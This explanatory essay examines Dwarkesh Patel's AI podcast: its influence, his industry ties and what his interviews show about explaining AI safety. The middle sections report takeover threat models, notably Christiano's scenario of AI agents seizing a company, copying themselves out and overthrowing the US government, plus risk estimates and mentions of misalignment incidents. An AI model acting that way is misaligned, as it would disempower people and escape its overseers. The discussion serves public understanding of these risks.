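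None of this involved technical talk about AI, and Patel's questions were not the only thing that drew people to him. He had lunch with Caplan nearly every day for part of that summer. Steve Kuhn, a former hedge fund manager who offered to invest in the podcast, remembered that Patel "commanded the room". Caplan writes in *My Dwarkesh Story* that Patel would probably have done just as well without him, but that he might have made the difference himself.

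Luck and attention from famous people also helped. Patel considers his first big success to be an essay about "miracle years" in science that Jeff Bezos shared on Twitter. He doesn't think it contained a big insight. It was one of several attempts and happened to catch Bezos's attention.

He also says that big names "just don't matter that much", which is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. He first realized that podcasting could be a viable career while selling advertisements for the Mark Zuckerberg episode, when he saw that he could afford a full-time editor. Before that money arrived, his business account was 23 cents overdrawn. Likes are a crude measure of an audience, but those on Patel's home page in early 2026 don't suggest indifference to fame. The Elon Musk interview had 314, against 89 for Adam Marblestone's on AI and the brain and 86 for a lecture by Paine.

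The show's subject probably also contributed to its influence. Patel got to know AI researchers as their work was becoming a huge industry. By August 2026, Dylan Patel was estimating the industry's capital spending for the year at a little over $1 trillion. Core Memory notes that Dwarkesh Patel interviewed most of the major players as language models rose to prominence. A less technical show with the same guests would very likely have grown too.

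### Other technical shows

Technical talk alone does not seem to explain the show's standing. Machine Learning Street Talk, hosted by Tim Scarfe, features long conversations with researchers about their papers and about theories of intelligence. Latent Space is a podcast for engineers who build products with AI models. Both are at least as technical as Patel's show, but they have received far less attention from the general press.

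That suggests technical level isn't enough to explain fame, but it is weaker evidence about influence on researchers. Nobody has surveyed them, so AI engineers may learn more from Latent Space than from Patel. The shows also differ in their guests, production and range of subjects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of technical level. Fridman's show is another counterexample, because it attracts many of the same guests, including the heads of AI labs, with much less preparation by Patel's account.

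Comparing Patel's episodes with one another is a little better, because the host and his friends stay roughly the same. By his ranking, the very technical episode with Douglas and Bricken was more popular than his interviews with the heads of AI labs. That is the best evidence that the technical level explains the show's influence, but those two guests were also close friends of his. The ranking also covers all viewers, most of whom are probably not AI researchers.

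### What Sarah Paine's popularity shows

Patel's most popular guest, Sarah Paine, has nothing to do with AI. He joked in *AMA* that, measured by minutes watched, he hosts the Sarah Paine podcast and occasionally talks about AI. Paine was a scholar whom the public hardly knew, but Patel told Mercury that the president of the Naval War College called her first interview the biggest media event in the college's history.

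Her success shows that the podcast can reach a very large audience without technical talk about AI or a famous guest. Because a great many viewers come for military history, the total audience is also a poor guide to how many researchers watch. Scale apparently noticed the interest in military history, since it used her lectures to advertise to the military.

The viewing figures don't show that AI researchers care little about technical depth. Researchers may be a small group who watch different episodes or don't watch at all. Branwen says there is apparently almost no overlap between people who will watch a Patel episode and people who will read a transcript, so the figures could miss many of the people who matter here. If anything, Paine's case supports Patel's own claim about preparation better than it supports the claim about technical level, because he interviewed her out of interest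 in her books and still had to know enough to question her.

### Is Patel too friendly to technology leaders?

The show may also be popular in the industry because it is easy on its guests. TIME reports that some critics find podcasts like Patel's too friendly to technology leaders, who can give meandering answers without the challenge they might face from the mainstream press. The Bloomberg newsletter that TIME links to was about Fridman, but the complaint could apply to any host who depends on access to guests. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes a wider "insular tech media sphere" and mutual distrust between it and journalism. If many researchers distrust reporters, Patel may appeal to them partly because he isn't one.

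Patel also has financial ties to the AI industry. In the *Dwarkesh Podcast* notes to Reiner Pope's May 2026 lecture on chips, he disclosed that he was an angel investor in Pope's company, MatX. He said in *AMA* that he had put the advertising money from the Zuckerberg episode into Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. Aschenbrenner, later a guest, used to run a foundation that supported the podcast in its early days. In August and September 2026, the sponsors included Grok Bot, a product of Musk's company xAI. Disclosure lets listeners allow for possible bias, but Patel still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the industry.

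Patel's views may also make him welcome at the labs. When Douglas said in *AMA* that the world is lucky with the people who run the labs, Patel agreed, saying that things could easily have turned out worse, with leaders who didn't even pay lip service to the idea that AI might take over. He has met most of the labs' leaders and may well be right, but this is also a view that people who work at a lab would like to hear.

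Patel's April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is the best evidence against the charge that he is too friendly to his guests. Huang runs the world's largest company and is used to interviews, so he was not an easy guest to challenge. Patel spent about 25 minutes on whether Google's AI chips, called TPUs, would break Nvidia's hold on the market, and over half an hour on whether Nvidia should sell chips to China. At one point Huang said, "I didn't wake up a loser". The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, wrote that Huang lost his calm and that his answers on both subjects were unconvincing.

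Patel could still have asked better questions without knowing more about the technology. One listener who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site loved the hard questions but felt that the conversation went in circles whenever Patel and Huang disagreed. The listener suggested that Patel restate Huang's position as a claim that selling chips to China would not speed up its AI work because China could make as many itself. The listener thought Huang would then have objected and had to admit that the sales do speed it up.

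The interview with Huang also doesn't settle whether Patel's investments affect his questions. MatX hopes to compete with Nvidia, so if Patel had already invested in MatX by April, he was pressing the head of a rival to his own investment. If he still owned Nvidia shares, he was acting against his own financial interest. Either way, he was willing to argue at length with one of the most powerful people in the industry. But Huang is not one of the researchers who teach Patel about AI and help him prepare. Patel also pressed his friend Bricken hard in 2024, about the weaknesses of a research method. It is easier to question a friend about that than about his employer's conduct.

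## What the show suggests about explaining AI safety

Patel's stated aim is to help people understand the arguments about AI, which is different from winning support for AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems acting against their developers' intentions. When Douglas asked him in *AMA* how he wanted the podcast to shape the world, Patel said his views were contradictory. He thinks something really good has a very high chance of reaching the relevant person, and people are generally reasonable, so a good argument will "go places". But he finds it very hard to know what that person ought to do. Because it is so easy to be wrong, for now he wants the show to be an "epistemic tool" that gives people a background understanding of the main arguments.

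He bases his view that good work gets noticed partly on a conversation with a famous blogger. The blogger said he discovered a good new writer about once a year, and everyone else discovered the same writer about a week later. So attention spreads fast once somebody prominent notices a writer, but the blogger could not count the good writers nobody had noticed.

Patel wrote in *The mission*, a December 2025 post, that he wanted the great debates about AI to happen on his podcast and to go well. He also doubted that interviews teach much. If he had learned little after a week of research and hours of conversation, he asked, "what hope is there for the audience?" One reader replied that listeners haven't done his reading, so they learn from the questions even when the answers disappoint him.

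### Who can use an expert-level interview

An interview can show researchers and decision-makers, who already know the vocabulary, exactly where a colleague disagrees with them and by how much. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Michaël Trazzi, 2025) borrows a list of three things a video can do: introduce people to a topic, persuade them to act, or inform people who already work in the field. Trazzi, who makes such videos himself, thinks technical podcasts like Patel's mainly inform people already in the field.

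Technically minded outsiders, such as programmers or scientists in other fields, can follow much of an episode and look up the rest. Trazzi describes learning about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) soon follows. Patel's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, was a good place to start and gave him a first intuition, but he needed other versions too. He grasped many more details when he read the full text while listening to the audio version, and two animated or dramatized videos later made the story more vivid.

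The general public gets the least from expert-level interviews, if the experiments on jargon are any guide, and will mostly meet them through a clip, a headline or a summary. An expert host also tends not to ask what newcomers want to know. In 2023 the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky talked for two hours with a YouTube host who doubted that AI was really intelligent. A forum user who shared the video in *Linkpost for Accursed Farms discussion debate with AI expert* thought it had gone badly, and remarked that people who know the subject ask very different questions from people who are just learning. A researcher who had practised only with hosts like Patel would be poorly prepared for that conversation.

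### Paul Christiano puts a number on the risk

Patel (2026) opened *Paul Christiano* by asking his guest to assess the situation. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run AI safety at a US government institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board. He answered that AI systems much better than humans at almost everything might exist within a year, that people would quite likely lose control of them during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that there was "a pretty severe risk" over the next 6 to 12 months.

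Christiano confirmed to Patel that he meant a risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity. When Patel asked how big the risk was, Christiano put it nearer to 10% than to 1% over the next year, and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. He also gave about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

Neither question contains jargon, but Patel needed to know that "risk" can mean anything from lost jobs to extinction, and that a specialist like Christiano would be willing to give a number.

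A listener can use the numbers to check whether the claims fit together, which isn't possible with a phrase like "a pretty severe risk". Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano as giving a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If this means half of the cases in which superintelligence arrives, the risk over the next year at full speed is about 1/3 × 1/2, or 17%, which is consistent with "significantly more than 10%".

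A newcomer could easily miss the conditions attached to the numbers. The episode's title says that AIs able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away, but omits the 1 in 3 and the assumption that nobody slows down. Patel also introduces Christiano as a co-inventor of RLHF without spelling out the abbreviation. It stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. Christiano's role in inventing it helps explain why the labs listen to him.

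Christiano wants the labs to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. This policy argument also takes some background, because the link between security and slowing down is clear only to someone who knows that a trained model is a file. A thief who copies the file has the whole system, and can keep running and improving it after its developer has stopped for safety reasons. Patel makes this connection more directly in his written introduction to the episode than Christiano does in his opening answer.

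In his commentary four days later, Mowshowitz tells readers that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have drawn in 2016. That is useful to a newcomer, who can't tell from the interview which parts of the argument are old. In his summary, Mowshowitz also puts the risk at more than 10% unless developers slow down significantly, and says they probably won't. Christiano's overall figure was about 10%, so someone who reads only the summary comes away with a somewhat higher estimate.

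The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström had responded even sooner. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) retells Christiano's scenario, in which a group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out, billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet, and the AIs then overthrow the US government. Häggström says the episode added to his sense that enormous changes may be months away rather than years, though he had written the week before that he was already moving toward that view.

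### Kokotajlo and Erdil narrow their disagreement

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel began by saying that Kokotajlo thinks AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years and that Erdil doesn't. Patel suggested that the crux of their disagreement was how soon superintelligence would arrive.

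Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how likely they thought a "software-only singularity" was. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AIs find ways to use it far more efficiently for AI research, which produces better AIs that repeat the process. This loop might produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought this 10–20% likely over the next three years, and said Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely.

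Patel introduced Kokotajlo as thinking that everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years. Kokotajlo was there to correct this a few minutes later. He thinks that people will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals unless AI companies slow down substantially. Even after years of interviews on the subject, Patel had left out the condition and made the outcome more definite.

Erdil defined the feedback loop but did not say what decides whether it speeds up or fizzles out. A simple model shows what matters. Suppose that every time the total amount of research ever done doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. Suppose also that AIs do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

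2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.25, this factor is about 0.87, so every doubling is 13% quicker than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the factor is about 1.19 and progress slows down. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether r is above 1 and how long it would stay there. A newcomer who heard only the phrase "software-only singularity" would have no idea that the argument depends on a quantity researchers can try to estimate.

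The two men also agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Evidence four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds). From 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. Patel's written summary gives Erdil's figure as "around 20%", the top of his range, which makes the gap look smaller.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates make their disagreement look larger. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A median is the year by which the probability reaches one half. Kokotajlo's probability reaches that level within three years, while Erdil's is at most 20% by then and has to rise by at least another 30 percentage points. A moderate difference about the next three years can therefore produce a gap of more than a decade between their dates.

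The same summary makes the episode easier to use by listing what they agreed on, including that it is a mistake to antagonize China if a global treaty may be needed. It also identifies a second crux, which is how well AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. The summary includes checkable predictions too. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

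Three days before this episode, Patel had replied to comments on his essay about recursive self-improvement. A reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because Jim did and was "not seeing" anything like what the essay described. Many people outside the field probably have the same doubt, but it didn't come up until a reader commented.

### The Yudkowsky interview

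Patel's 2023 interview with Yudkowsky shows the strengths and limits of the format when it has little written support. Patel spent most of the roughly four-hour conversation proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone.

Patel suggested that a model trained on human text might start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor doesn't become the character he plays, and that a model which learns to predict everyone on the internet is not any one of them. Patel asked whether training on human text at least made a good outcome more likely than training that didn't draw on human psychology. Yudkowsky allowed that it might make one ten times more likely, but said this didn't help when the starting probability was nearly zero. Patel objected that being wary is different from having no hope. They agreed that human text improved the odds, but disagreed about what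 the odds were to begin with.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, singled out Yudkowsky's remark that without a detailed model, you need to work out which space to spread a maximum-entropy distribution over. Such a distribution is as even as your knowledge allows. If you know only that there are n possibilities, each gets a probability of 1/n, so the probabilities depend on what you count as a possibility. In a hypothetical case, two people who both admit ignorance could give very different odds of human survival. One counts two outcomes, survival and extinction, and gives survival a 50% chance. The other counts 1,000 goals an AI might end up with, only one of which leaves people alive, and gives survival a 0.1% chance.

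Other commenters were less satisfied. One wished that Yudkowsky had spent the time on a coherent paper with definitions and references, "citable, attackable". The same commenter found it hard to search the transcript for new arguments because people don't speak in correct grammar. Another understood that Yudkowsky saw human augmentation as a way out, but couldn't tell whether he meant productivity, new drugs or something else. Yudkowsky had said he meant making people smarter, and had mentioned neurofeedback and simulated brains, but those remarks are easy to miss in a four-hour conversation.

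A reader on a different forum had the opposite experience, and said he learned Yudkowsky's views more efficiently from the interview than from the essays. He wanted someone to collect the best exchanges into a list of common questions, and to bring in opponents with more technical knowledge. The episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil comes close to meeting the second request.

### Counting minutes

Whether a technical interview is worth making also depends on what else the time and money could do. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels with a single measure. He worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds such projects. They calculated

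quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

and divided the result by the cost in dollars, after subtracting the channel's revenue.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random human counts as 1, most audiences fall between 1 and 10, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well it comes across. The average video by the safety educator Robert Miles is set at 1. Qm is how closely the message matches the evaluator's values, from 1 for exactly what he wants to say down to −1 for its opposite.

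By Abramovitch's figures, good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar would buy 10 unadjusted minutes if spent on paying people the average global income to watch, and about 8 if spent on YouTube advertising. Channels that earned money did best, as did well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes, while long podcasts generally did worse.

In an invented example, a 15-minute video for a broad audience gets 1,000,000 views, and viewers watch 40% of it on average, for a total of 6 million minutes. A 90-minute technical interview gets 100,000 views, and viewers watch 30% of it on average, for a total of 2.7 million minutes. If everything else is equal, the interview has the higher weighted total when each minute its audience watches is given more than about 2.2 times (6/2.7) the weight of a minute watched by the broad audience.

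Abramovitch gave technical podcasts an audience weight of about 6 and Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, a weight of 4. The podcast weight is only 1.5 times as high, which isn't enough for the interview to match the explainer. The interview would fall further behind if people watched less of it. Trazzi reported that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, and at that rate the interview would need 5.6 times the explainer's audience weight to match it.

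The weight for the message is awkward for a show like Patel's. Suppose a donor gives Kokotajlo's views a weight of 1 and Erdil's a weight of −0.5, and each speaks for half the episode. The average is 0.25, so the debate scores a quarter of what Kokotajlo would score alone. That may suit a donor who wants to spread one message, but it penalizes Patel's effort to let people hear the best arguments on both sides.

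Patel was not in the ranking. Chen thought he should be included because his channel reaches important people, while Abramovitch thought very few of Patel's videos counted as AI safety. Patel was the reason Abramovitch informally polled about 50 people, asking in various wordings who their favourite AI safety creator was or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and nobody named Patel. A few said they worked in AI safety partly because of Miles's videos.

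Nearly all of the 50 were people Abramovitch met around one San Francisco venue and at a regular social event, so they were not a representative sample of the public. The question also asked for AI safety creators, and someone who watches every Patel episode might still not think of him as one. In the discussion afterwards, Abramovitch cited Jane Street's spending on advertising with shows like Patel's as a sign that a fairly small audience can be very valuable. The case for leaving Patel out has also weakened since, because in August 2026 he debated recursive self-improvement with Ryan Greenblatt, after a series of misalignment and hacking incidents. Mowshowitz warned readers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* that they would want to know about those incidents first.

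### Watching and acting

Trazzi argues that viewer-minutes, which measure exposure, are the wrong metric if the goal is action. His example is a Siliconversations video made entirely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi understands that it produced far fewer emails. He proposes multiplying views by the share that lead to the requested action. He admits that this could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

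Another objection is that the hundredth minute probably matters less to a viewer than the first. In the invented comparison, the average viewer watches 6 minutes of the broad video or 27 minutes of the interview. If the benefit grows with the square root of the minutes, the broad video scores 1,000,000 × √6, or 2.4 million, and the interview scores 100,000 × √27, or 0.52 million. The interview's audience would then have to be worth 4.7 times as much for the interview to match the broad video. Abramovitch answers that long videos are much more likely than short ones to make people act, which would lower this figure, but neither side has good data.

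80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published unusually detailed figures for its own videos. Its film about *AI 2027* cost about $160,000, including staff time, and was watched for 1.4 million hours, at 11 cents an hour. The organisation guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less engaged and less likely to be the people it wants to reach, though they are also less likely to have found it otherwise. By that guess, the film was worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. The value of an hour of watching is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, so a calculation that depends on a factor of 2.2 can't settle whether to make broad videos or technical interviews.

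### What a safety researcher could copy

Preparation is the easiest of Patel's habits to adopt. He spends about a week learning a guest's field. A safety researcher already knows the field and would do better to spend that time studying the strongest opponents' arguments and what newcomers misunderstand.

Christiano's and Kokotajlo's positions became clear once they said what would happen, by when, how likely it was, and on what condition. Researchers can easily ask colleagues for all four, and can give them to a journalist who asks only how worried they are. The condition needs the most care, since both Patel's introduction of Kokotajlo and the title of the Christiano episode left it out.

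Most people can also write a short summary that includes the numbers, publish a transcript with links, and reply later to objections. Patel has come to value writing for its own sake. He says in *The mission* that his essays have done better than he expected, including one he wrote in an afternoon about AI's inability to keep learning on the job. Sam Altman and Hassabis later called the same problem a major bottleneck, although Patel says he can't know whether either had read the essay.

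Access is harder to copy. Few researchers could get an OpenAI board member to talk for an hour and a half, and a new channel would not have Patel's audience. He took years to find the friends who suggest his questions, and living in San Francisco helped. Access may also be losing some of its value. Patel expects the best people to become less able to explain their thinking openly as AI becomes more closed off, and a safety researcher outside the labs may be freer to talk than his guests are.

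A reader of *The mission* suggested that two people who disagree could exchange arguments by email and condense them into an essay. This format would need no studio or famous host, and both people would have time to look things up. The LessWrong commenter would also get a text he could cite and attack.
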